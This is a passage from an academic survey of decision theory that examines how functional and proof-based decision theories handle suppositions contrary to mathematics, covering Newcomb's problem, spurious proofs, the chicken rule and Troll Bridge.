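Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, begins with the possible states instead of a list of variables. One can define many variables on any set of states, and many will be functions of one another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, has methods for inferring the order of variables from data. Garrabrant points out that these methods lack tools for variables so closely related, at least without data from interventions.

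His alternative treats a variable as a way of dividing the states into groups, one for each value. Some variables serve as the factors. Each factor must have at least two values, and choosing one value for every factor must pick out exactly one state, so every combination of the factors' values is possible. All other variables are functions of the factors.

If LDL and HDL can each be low or high, there are four states, and LDL and HDL can serve as the factors. The total is a function of both. Garrabrant defines a variable's history as the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of LDL contains only LDL, and the history of the total contains both LDL and HDL. One variable is before another if its history is contained in the other's, so LDL is before the total. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors, so LDL and HDL are orthogonal.

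One can intervene by taking the values of some factors from one state and the rest from another. For example, combining one patient's LDL with another's HDL always produces one of the four states. The total always equals the sum of LDL and HDL, because nobody can set it separately from them. Two variables that carry the same information, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, divide the states in the same way and count as a single variable.

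However, there is more than one way to choose the factors. Instead of LDL and HDL, one could use LDL and "match", a variable for whether LDL and HDL are at the same level. Each of the four states still corresponds to exactly one combination of values. HDL would then be a function of LDL and "match", so LDL would come before HDL. Determining which variables come first therefore requires evidence beyond the states themselves, such as their probabilities.

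### Theorems as variables

Let A be the sum 6,288 + 1,048 and let B be the sum 1,048 + 6,288. Setting A to 7,337 and B to 7,336 would combine values that can't occur together, just as Martha can't say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". We can rule this out by requiring A and B to be equal. If we then set A to 7,337 and disconnect B, B will also change to 7,337.

Setting A to 7,337 works only if A has that value in some allowed state. A total cholesterol of 200 is possible as long as its components add up to 200. But A cannot be 7,337, whatever values the other variables take. If the allowed states are the mathematically possible ones, A is 7,336 in all of them, and any claim about setting it to 7,337 is vacuously true. Disconnecting other variables doesn't help, because that removes equations but not the mathematical constraint on A.

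The modeller can still put states with false sums into the allowed set, since the definition that Beckers and colleagues give accepts any set of states. She must then decide which laws of arithmetic these states obey. Take the supposition that 2 × 6 is 13, and consider a small model with three variables for 2 × 6, 2 × 7 and the step between them. Their equations give them the values 12, 14 and 2, and the only constraint is that 2 × 7 equals 2 × 6 plus the step. Setting 2 × 6 to 13 has these results:

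| Disconnected | 2 × 7 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No allowed state | No allowed state |
| 2 × 7 | 15 | 2 |
| Step | 14 | 1 |
| 2 × 7 and step | Any number that is 13 more than the step | Any number |

The second row matches the earlier sequence with one broken step, and the third row matches the earlier sequence with a single altered product. Supposing that 2 × 6 is 13 is therefore ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol to 200, and we can remove the ambiguity by specifying what to disconnect. The ambiguity would not matter for anything that depended only on 2 × 6, just as it did not matter for heart disease when that depended only on total cholesterol.

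The model gives these answers because it keeps one law of multiplication and leaves out nearly everything else about the numbers, including why 2 × 6 is 12. It also uses ordinary addition to calculate 13 + 2 = 15. So the constraint can make a choice about arithmetic precise, but it doesn't justify making that choice or allowing a state with a false product.

The cicada model of Baron and colleagues has no constraints, and it violates the requirement of independent fixability. One of its interventions makes it false that 13 and 17 share no factor above 1 with 2 or 3 but leaves both numbers prime, even though a prime shares no factor above 1 with any smaller positive whole number.

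One might instead combine the related facts into one variable, as with Martha's greeting. But arithmetical facts are so closely connected that each value of this variable would have to be a whole arithmetic, such as ordinary arithmetic, one with a single altered product or one with a broken step. Although choosing among them would be unambiguous, the modeller would have to work out each one in advance, so the model would no longer help anyone find out how a change spreads.

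In a factored set, a theorem is true in every state, so no factor is needed to determine it and its history is empty. Under Garrabrant's definitions, it is therefore before every variable and orthogonal to every variable, including itself. Every theorem also puts all the states into one group, so "5 + 7 = 12" and Fermat's Last Theorem are the same variable. A factor must have at least two values, so no theorem can be a factor.

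We could give A a second value by adding states. Suppose one factor is A, which can be 7,336 or 7,337, and the other is whether a calculator works. A working calculator displays A, and a broken one displays nothing. The history of the display then contains both factors, so A is before the display, as functional decision theory requires. B causes no problem either, because it is the same variable as A.

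But anyone who thinks a calculator with its present circuits would still display 7,336 if the sum were 7,337 will object to the added state in which the sum is 7,337 and the calculator "works" by displaying 7,337. Factored sets let us reason consistently from that state once we include it, but they don't determine whether we should include it.

### Equations for dependence between necessary facts

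Some philosophers write equations between necessary facts because they think one such fact can depend on another. They call this non-causal dependence "grounding". For instance, the set whose only member is Socrates seems to exist because Socrates does, and not the other way round. Neither can exist without the other, so a constraint between them would be symmetric. The equation Set = Socrates adds a direction. Changing Socrates to 0, meaning that he doesn't exist, makes Set 0 too, but changing Set to 0 leaves Socrates at 1.

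The same reasoning seems to apply to things that, unlike Socrates, exist necessarily, such as the empty set and the set whose only member is the empty set. Kocurek lists Schaffer (2016), Wilson (2018), and Baron and colleagues among those who extend causal models to variables for facts that could not have been otherwise. Such models have an advantage over closest-worlds theories because an equation can represent one necessary fact as depending on another. A theory that uses only possible worlds cannot represent this dependence, since necessary facts all hold in the same worlds.

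However, being able to calculate with an equation doesn't establish that an intervention makes sense. We could write Loud = min(Hello, Volume), where Hello is 1 if Martha says "hello", Volume is 1 if she uses a loud voice, and Loud is 1 if she says "hello" loudly. This equation is correct in every possible case. A computer could also carry out the intervention that sets Hello to 0 and Loud to 1 without reporting an error, even though Martha can't say "hello" loudly without saying "hello".

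A non-vacuist might answer that Martha does behave that way in some impossible worlds. This would give the setting a meaning, but one that comes from the impossible worlds and not from the equation. We would again have to ask which impossible worlds to consider.

It can also be hard to tell whether an equation is right. The reversed equation, Socrates = Set, fits the actual facts just as well, since both exist. The two equations differ only in what they imply about interventions. Under the reversed one, removing the set would remove Socrates. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but hold that once someone has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. In ordinary causal models, people can find out which are correct by experiment. If we push a barometer's needle up, the air pressure doesn't rise, so the arrow must run from the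 pressure to the reading. But nobody can make a theorem false and see what happens to another theorem.

Definitions might replace experiments as a way to decide which direction an arrow should point. Peano's rules for multiplication define each product from the previous one, which gives a reason to draw the arrow from 2 × 6 to 2 × 7. The rules could not run the other way, because there is no last product to start from. But definitions don't provide a direction for every pair of related facts. Under the usual rules for addition, one finds 6,288 + 1,048 by counting up from 6,288, and 1,048 + 6,288 by counting up from 1,048, so neither calculation uses the result of the other. Even where definitions do give a direction, they specify how to calculate the true value of 2 × 7, not what it would be if 2 × 6 were 13.

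Kocurek acknowledges that there are methods for discovering causal structure but none for discovering what depends on an impossibility. He doubts that one graph is right for all purposes, and suggests developing graphs for particular applications. Artificial agents might learn which graphs bring them the best results across a range of typical situations. A graph chosen this way could be useful for decisions even if nobody could say what made its claims about false theorems true.

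## Adding a mathematical node to a decision problem

A functional decision theorist needs only one mathematical node, which represents the output of the function that her own reasoning computes. She sets this node to each available act in turn and compares the results.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

The idea grew out of discussions on LessWrong, a web forum. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which can read its own source code and has to choose an output. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, expressed a similar idea in causal graphs by treating a decision as the output of an abstract computation and giving that computation its own node. This kind of node can represent uncertainty about the result of any computation, such as a sum (LessWrong Wiki, *Timeless decision theory*).

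A graph with only physical variables can't represent every correlation between an act and a prediction. Suppose the agent knows exactly which program she and the predictor both run, and how each of them came to run it, but has not worked out what it returns. She still expects the prediction to match her act, although she knows every physical cause they share. She is uncertain only about what the program returns, which is a mathematical fact, so her graph needs a node for that fact.

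Functional decision theory keeps this node. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, so the contents of the opaque box, which depend causally on the prediction, also depend on the agent's function. Levinstein and Soares (2020) note in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a prediction can depend on the agent's function even if the predictor made it before the agent was born.

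Causal and functional decision theorists calculate expected utility in the same way, except that they set different variables:

- Causal: EU(a) = Σₛ Pr(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)
- Functional: EU(a) = Σₛ Pr(s | do(F(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

Here s ranges over states of the world, such as the opaque box being full, and u(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. F is the agent's decision function, which returns an act given inputs that include her probabilities P and her graph G. Setting F's output changes everything that subjunctively depends on it, not only the effects of the act.

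The graph G must therefore contain a node for what F returns when applied to G. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this self-reference harmless. The agent needs only a name for the output, not its value, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

### Newcomb's problem with the new node

Let Output stand for F(P, G). In the earlier model of Newcomb's problem, Output replaces the agent's disposition in the equations for Act and Prediction, and everything else stays the same. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 under do(Output = one box) and 0.01 under do(Output = two boxes). One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so a functional decision theorist takes one box.

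Evidential decision theorists get the same two figures, but an intervention, unlike conditioning, works even if the agent is certain what she will do. This matters because anyone who follows the calculation can see that a functional decision theorist takes one box. The agent therefore believes that the opaque box is almost certainly full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still should not take the extra $1,000 as well, because to evaluate two-boxing she has to suppose that her function returned "two boxes", and under that supposition the box is probably empty.

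At this step she supposes a mathematical falsehood. Her function returns "one box", so do(Output = one box) sets the node to the value it already has, while do(Output = two boxes) contradicts mathematics. For an agent whose function returns "two boxes", do(Output = one box) is the impossible intervention. Either way, one of the two figures describes something that could not have happened. The steps from Prediction to Box and from Box to Payoff are ordinary causal reasoning. The arrows from Output to Act and to Prediction are unusual because they let a false mathematical statement change physical events.

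The intervention also separates the function's output from its definition. F is defined to return the act with the highest expected utility, and $990,000 is more than $11,000, so F could not return "two boxes" if we held both facts fixed. The agent keeps the arithmetic but stops assuming that F returns what its definition requires. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes the same step in the earlier theory as surgery that severs the output of the expected utility formula from the formula's initial conditions.

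Yudkowsky and Soares respond that the causal decision theorist's supposition is no better. He imagines his act changing while the output of his decision function stays the same, which they compare to imagining that a well-functioning calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048. The comparison shows that his supposition is strange, but not that it is equally impossible, because calculators can malfunction and people can fail to do what their reasoning recommends.

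### Which correlations the node preserves

One could avoid the falsehood by intervening on the act instead. Levinstein and Soares think this has an unacceptable cost, and they illustrate it with a case that they find clearer than Newcomb's problem. Death, a perfect predictor, tells an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already gone by his prediction of where she will be, and she survives if she is somewhere else. She can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk with the gods. Her payoffs are as follows:

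| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, one of the two cities is better for the agent than Olympus, so a causal decision theorist never climbs. But Death will be in whichever city she chooses, so she would get 0 there and 500 on Olympus. If she sets Output instead of Act, Death's location changes with her choice, and she climbs. However, an evidential decision theorist also climbs, without supposing anything false about mathematics. The case therefore supports taking the correlation into account, not specifically adding the mathematical node.

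Yudkowsky distinguishes his theory from evidential decision theory with an imaginary gene that causes both gum chewing and fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, 8% of those who chew gum die, compared with 11% of those who don't. Chewing gum therefore lowers everyone's risk of death, but people who chew it probably have the gene, so a simple evidential decision theorist avoids it. A functional decision theorist chews gum because her graph has no arrow from Output to the gene.

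No arrow can run from the gene to Output either. Levinstein and Soares make this point about a similar case, in which a brain lesion affects whether people shoot a despot. Mathematics fixes the output of a deterministic function once its inputs are given, so no lesion can change it. The lesion must affect the act in another way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which is about smoking, the lesion changes the agent's preferences and so determines which of two functions she computes. Their graph has a node for each function's output, and the lesion determines which output controls the act.

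Observations also work differently in this theory. A causal decision theorist who sees that a box is full updates her probabilities and then intervenes on her act. A functional decision theorist intervenes on a different node, the output of her function given that observation. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees that it is full. If her function returned "one box" for this observation, she would expect $990,010, assuming she takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. If it returned "two boxes", she would expect $11,000, because she would probably have seen an empty box. So she takes only the second box.

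MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a case in which the same reasoning looks much worse. An agent can take a box on the left, which contains a bomb, or pay $100 to take an empty box on the right. A predictor simulated the agent, predicted that she would go right, and therefore put the bomb on the left, leaving a note that says so. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to functional decision theory, the agent should go left and burn to death, because if her function had returned "left", there would almost certainly have been no bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their verdict on the transparent boxes by arguing that agents who would take both rarely see a full one. The same defence could be made here, since an agent who goes left almost never finds a bomb. But that is a reason to be such an agent before the prediction is made, and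 MacAskill is asking what the agent should do once she has read the note.

### The graphical attempt

These graphs give definite answers because someone has already drawn the arrows. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider how an agent could draw the arrows herself. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

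In a causal graph, no arrow connects the two agents' acts. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so a causal decision theorist defects. Soares and Fallenstein add a "logical node", A(), for the output of the algorithm that both agents run, with an arrow to each act. Setting A() to "cooperate" is worth 2 and setting it to "defect" is worth 1, so the agent cooperates.

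Making this a general method requires a way to construct the graph from a description of the world. A physically accurate description contains transistors or neurons, but no node labelled "algorithm". The agent has to identify the algorithm among these parts and recognise the same algorithm in her opponent, who may run it in another programming language or in a deliberately obscured form.

Even a perfect way of finding exact copies of the agent would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who matches the agent's act 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The right graph seems to have arrows from both A() and a source of randomness to the opponent's act. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent should cooperate whenever the opponent matches her more than 75% of the time. A procedure that looked only for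 exact copies would miss this opponent, so the agent would defect.

The other difficulty is how a change to one logical node should affect the rest. If A() changes, an algorithm that refers to A() explicitly should change too, but Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens to algorithms that only correlate with it or that rely on an imperfect model of the agent. They say that answering this requires a better notion of how "changing" one logical fact can "affect" another. If we had one, they add, we might not need the graph, because the whole environment is itself an algorithm and the agent could work out directly how the environment would respond to a change in A(). They pursue this idea in their other attempt, which searches for proofs.

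### What should change with the output

In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher (2010) quotes a rule for TDT under which the agent treats her choice as determining the result of her computation, and therefore all instances of that computation and of any other computation that depends on it. The rule does not specify which other computations depend on hers.

An exact copy with the same input is the easiest case. Levinstein and Soares hold that, on any correct theory of such suppositions, if one copy returned a certain act, all the others would too. If a copy receives a different input, however, its output is a separate mathematical fact with its own node.

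If a program has been rewritten, returning the same output as the original in the situation at hand is not enough for the two to share a node. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a machine that always cooperates. If she cooperates, their outputs match. If she therefore counted the machine as a copy of herself, she would cooperate and get 2, although she could defect and get 3. Requiring the two programs to agree in every situation would rule out the machine, but it would also rule out a near-copy of the agent that differs only in some unrelated situation.

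One could also identify programs by the steps they carry out. A rewritten program then gets its own node, and the agent must decide whether to draw an arrow to it from the node for her own program. A proof that the two programs always agree would give her a reason to connect them, but it would not determine the arrow's direction. Also, no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they always agree.

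Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's program, and Levinstein and Soares allow for this. In one version of their story, Death looks up the agent's location in an appointment book. They say that if the agent considers the book reliable, what is written there depends on her function. They treat eye colour differently. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor goes only by eye colour, they say a blue-eyed agent who knows this should take both, because the prediction doesn't depend on her function.

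MacAskill argues that most real predictions are more like the second case. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or how the agent chose in the past. If functional decision theorists take both boxes whenever the predictor isn't running their algorithm, they will do so in most versions of Newcomb's problem. He reports that Abram Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill thinks accepting it gives up much of the theory's motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory and never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

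His example about nationality is weaker than it looks. If the agent knows that she is English and that the predictor goes only by nationality, she already knows the prediction. She learns nothing more about the box from her choice, so even an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes. The objection is stronger when she knows only that the predictor is usually right, because she then has to decide whether to draw an arrow without knowing what it would represent.

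Levinstein and Soares suggest that agents can partly infer dependence from their conditional probabilities. However, Yudkowsky and Soares draw different graphs for Newcomb's problem and the smoking case, even though they use the same probabilities for both and change only the names of the variables. The difference between a predictor and a lesion therefore can't come from the probabilities.

Suppose that a mathematician has already proved that the agent's function returns "one box", and that the predictor relied on this proof. To get the intended answer, functional decision theorists have to let the predictor's conclusion change when they set Output to "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares accept something like this, since their predictor may reach her prediction by reasoning about functional decision theory. But each step of a correct proof follows from the axioms and the function's definition,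 so if the conclusion were different, either the mathematician would have made a mistake or one of those premises would have been different too. If we instead hold the theorem fixed, Output can only be "one box", and the agent can't evaluate taking two boxes.

A general theorem is harder to place. Suppose someone has proved that F always returns the act with the highest expected utility, and other people use this theorem to predict what the agent will do in other situations. Setting Output to "two boxes" makes the theorem false in one case. We could let the theorem fail only in that case, which leaves the other predictions unchanged, or let it fail in similar cases too, which changes them. The choice resembles the one between altering one product and breaking one step in a sequence of products, and the definition of F does not determine which to choose.

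MacAskill thinks the change would spread much further. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he imagines that the closest world where 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336 has no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. A functional decision theorist can answer that she changes only what is downstream of the node in her graph, rather than looking for the closest world. This makes the answer manageable, but whether it is right depends entirely on whether she has drawn the graph correctly.

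### Whether there is a fact about which function a system computes

Someone who draws an arrow from a function to a physical system assumes that the system computes that function. MacAskill denies that there is an objective fact about which function a system computes. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The foreign calculator might compute the negative of each sum, or it might compute the same function as ours in a notation where the minus sign marks positive numbers. In his view, there are only the two physical processes and our interpretations of them. If so, whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm depends only on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and functional decision theory does not determine what she should do.

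In this example, though, the choice of interpretation doesn't change what depends on the sum. If the sum were 7,337, the foreign calculator would display "−7,337" on either reading. For the decision, it matters whether the display varies with the sum, not whether we call it the same function. Likewise, it doesn't matter which symbol a simulation prints for "one box" if the predictor fills the box whenever that symbol appears, because the symbol's effect comes from its physical connection to the box.

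Other cases are harder to dismiss. An electronic gate that outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for 1 and low for 0, but it computes "or" if high stands for 0 and low for 1. When one input is high and the other low, the output is low, because "1 and 0" gives 0 on the first reading and because "0 or 1" gives 1 on the second. If "1 and 0" gave 1 while the facts about "or" stayed the same, the output would be high on the first reading but still low on the second. Each operation can be defined from the other using "not", so we can make the readings agree by also changing the matching fact about "or". But then we are again deciding which mathematical facts should change together.

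MacAskill says the best response would be an account of when two physical processes perform the same computation. He doubts such an account will help, because most require only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and many such mappings exist. Under one of them, part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. If the algorithm returned something else, the economy would then change too, for reasons that have nothing to do with her choice.

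One could rule out such coincidences by requiring the mapping to hold for other inputs. A calculator gives the right sum for millions of pairs of numbers, but the economy presumably would not follow the agent's algorithm if she faced a different problem. However, this requirement does not exclude the second reading of the gate, which is correct for every input.

An agent who is unsure what the predictor computes could also consider several graphs. Levinstein and Soares give a general version of their formula that weights each graph by its probability. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing if the prediction depends on her function and $1,000 less if it does not. She should therefore take one box if she gives the graph with this dependence a probability above 1/980, or about 0.1%.

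The weighting also partly answers another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a physical process that influences both the agent's choice and the contents of the box and gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch the theory's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing. If the agent's probability for the first graph rises gradually, so does the expected value of one-boxing relative to two-boxing, although her choice still switches at some point, as it does in any theory with two options. But these probabilities make sense only if one of the graphs is correct, and none is if MacAskill is right that there is no fact about what the process computes.

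### What the theory's authors concede

Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally replace the do operator with a "true" operator, which would take a logical statement and return the agent's probabilities for a scenario in which that statement holds. They say it is not clear how to define this operator. Some functional decision theorists hope to condition on logical facts instead, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that no formal definition of conditional probability works for false logical statements. They therefore require someone to supply the dependency graph as an input.

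They concede that this puts their formula on "shakier philosophical foundations" than the causal one. They do not claim that a satisfactory graph exists, at least within the standard framework of causal models. They call inferring subjunctive dependencies from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Levinstein and Soares concede that there is no full theory of suppositions contrary to logic, or of the similarity between functions that they need to handle imperfect predictors. They say that functional decision theory needs a more developed account to succeed, unless someone specifies the theory in another way. Kocurek discusses one such way, related to a suggestion by Schwarz, in which the agent supposes that she has a different function. Soares and Fallenstein go further in their paper on the two attempts, saying it is unclear whether it is even meaningful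 to ask which laws of logic would fail and what else would change as a result.

Despite these gaps, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. People also notice when others are predicting them and take it into account. An agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction of her act would change if her function's output were different. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while the agent in Newcomb's problem may be almost certain what her function returns and still have to suppose the other output, which she then has good reason to think impossible.

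Levinstein and Soares rely on examples where they think the right dependencies are obvious, which is enough to compare the theory's verdicts with its rivals' in those examples. MacAskill replies that without an account of the suppositions, nobody can check whether the verdicts follow from the theory, and he calls it "a promissory note". He is right about predictors that work in unknown or indirect ways. The dispute is narrower for an exact copy with the same input, because everyone agrees that the two outputs must match, and the causal decision theorist denies only that this should affect her choice.

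## Deriving consequences by proof instead of intervention

In their second attempt, Soares and Fallenstein drop the logical graph. The agent instead searches for proofs of statements of the form "if my program outputs a, the payoff is u" and performs the act with the best payoff it can prove. These statements are ordinary mathematics, so the agent doesn't have to set any mathematical node to a false value.

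### The search for proofs

The agent is a program, A, with access to its own code and to the code of its environment, E, which is a program that runs A and computes the payoff. A goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, and for each payoff u it goes through the available acts. It returns the first act a for which Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "A() = a → E() = u". The arrow means only that either A() is not a or E() is u. If PA proves no such statement for any act and payoff, A returns the first act on its list.

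In the prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, A first looks for a proof that one of its acts yields 3, the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates. It finds no proof for either act, because both players run A and so act the same way. It then looks for a proof that an act yields 2 and finds one for cooperating, since if A() is "cooperate", both players cooperate and each gets 2. A therefore cooperates.

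If PA can prove that the opponent's program always matches A, the search takes this into account without anyone having to draw an arrow from A to the opponent. This works even if the opponent's program is in another programming language.

The procedure is impractical because no program can determine for every statement whether PA proves it, so A would need an oracle like those in computability theory. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they want to define the best act, not to build a working agent. A more serious restriction is that PA must be able to prove what the payoff would be. It may not be able to if the payoff depends on chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what A will do.

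The arrow is also weaker than a counterfactual. It is true whenever its if-clause is false, as both vacuists and non-vacuists accept. If A cooperates, then "if A defects, the payoff is 3" is true, and so is the same statement with any other payoff. The proposal therefore depends on A not finding proofs of the statements with wrong payoffs.

### The choice between $5 and $10

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this can go wrong when an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and receives whichever it takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 leads to one payoff and taking $10 leads to a lower one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

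The agent can find such a proof, though we would not expect it to. If it takes the $5, the statement "if it takes the $10, the payoff is $0" is true only because its if-clause is false. To prove the statement on that ground, the agent would apparently have to know its choice before making it. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, explains how the agent can still find a proof.

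By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it also proves outright. So to show that PA proves P, it is enough to prove this implication in PA.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, the payoff is $5, and if it takes the $10, the payoff is $0." The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P. With enough time, the agent finds this proof or another one that ranks the $5 higher, and takes the $5.
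2. The payoff is then $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if PA proves P, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the agent and the environment, so PA can reproduce it.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
5. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and P is true. But the $10 appears worthless only because the agent doesn't take it, and the agent doesn't take it because it appears worthless, so Demski and Garrabrant call the proof "spurious". A longer search doesn't help, since it is more likely to reach the spurious proof.

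Checking proofs more carefully does not help either, because a spurious proof contains no error. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and acts on it only if it is valid. A malicious source can still mislead this agent with a spurious proof. Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.

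The order of the proof search affects which bill the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is lopsided, since it takes the $10 only by default. An agent that tried short proofs first and acted on any proof about both bills would take the $10, because the correct payoffs follow quickly from the environment's code. But if someone rewrote the environment to pay the same amounts in a way that was harder to analyse, the spurious proof might be shorter, because it bypasses the complicated part.

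*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that for this more even-handed kind of agent, the spurious argument also requires the agent to know that it would find a proof of "if I take the $10, the payoff is $0" before any proof that gives the $10 a higher payoff. Without this requirement, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

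Soares and Fallenstein's procedure is safe in this respect when it analyses itself, because it considers the best payoff first. If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 leads to the best possible payoff, since a conditional with a false if-clause is true. The $10 would then look attractive, so the proof would not lead the agent to reject it.

However, the procedure can fail when it analyses a program other than the agent's own. Suppose the acts High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and a program always chooses Low. PA proves that this program never chooses Medium, so it also proves that if the program chooses Medium, the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it identifies Medium as the program's best act. Starting with the best payoff protects the agent's own choice, but the implications are still not a reliable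 guide to what would happen.

### Performing any act that one proves one will not perform

Since the spurious proofs depend on the agent's knowledge of its own act, one could try making the act slightly unpredictable. This would also keep conditional probabilities defined for every act. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes an agent that will perform the best act only if cosmic rays damage it. Given that it performs this act, the agent expects to be damaged and to pay a large sum to be reset, so the best act may look worse than the alternative.

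An agent could instead try each act at random from time to time and learn from the results. Demski and Garrabrant object that a random act can have different consequences from a deliberate one. In their example, such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft, but would not hire an agent whose code made it steal as a policy. The agent would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about deliberate theft from its random thefts.

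*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) uses a rule that Vladimir Nesov devised. Before considering any payoffs, the agent checks whether its formal system proves that the agent will not perform some act. If so, the agent performs that act. Otherwise, it looks for a provable payoff for each act and chooses the act with the highest payoff. Slepnev calls this playing "chicken with the universe", and others call it the chicken rule.

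As long as PA proves only truths, the agent never has to use the rule. If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, and proved this about no other act, the agent would take the $10 and make the theorem false. If PA proved this about both bills, the agent would take one of them and again make a theorem false. So PA cannot prove of either bill that the agent won't take it.

This removes the spurious proofs. PA can prove from the environment's code that taking the $10 pays $10. If PA could also prove that taking the $10 pays $0, then it could prove that the agent does not take the $10, and it cannot prove that. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10.

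The rule also works in Newcomb's problem. In Slepnev's version, the environment runs the agent's program once to fill the opaque box and once to determine the act. PA proves from the environment's code alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. The rule ensures that PA proves no other payoffs for these acts, so the agent takes one box. More generally, the agent performs whichever act its formal system proves to be best. If the agent can't find a payoff for every act, the procedure fails.

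Benson-Tilsen proves that a simple agent that knows its search order can be sure of the best result only if it looks for the highest possible payoff first, which has the same effect as the rule. He still finds the rule unsatisfying, because it makes the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge. It's also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule.

The rule only prevents PA from proving that the agent does not take both boxes. The agent's act is still a mathematical fact, and anyone who assumes that PA proves only truths can work out what it is, as Slepnev does when he shows that the agent takes one box. With that extra assumption, one can again prove that if the agent takes both boxes, the payoff is any amount one likes.

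PA therefore stays consistent when we add this supposition. One reader of Slepnev's post thought this might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, since it gives a consistent theory of what follows from each act. But the supposition is still false, so the theory must imply something false about the rest of mathematics. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take both boxes only if PA proves that it won't, because otherwise it finds the correct payoffs and takes one. So if we suppose in PA that the agent takes both, we can derive that PA has proved a falsehood.

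### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a decision problem in which this consequence hurts the agent. The agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so the bridge should be safe.

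The agent takes the act for which it can prove the highest payoff, and it avoids the spurious proofs that arise in the choice between $5 and $10. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10."

1. Suppose PA proves Q, and the agent crosses anyway. The agent would do this only if PA also proved that crossing is worth 10 or 0.
2. Crossing can't have two different payoffs, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
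3. PA then also proves that if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10, because the if-clause is false. From the agent's code, PA can work out that the agent crosses when there is such a proof.
4. PA therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it does not. So PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. This shows that if PA proves Q, Q is true. PA can reproduce the argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

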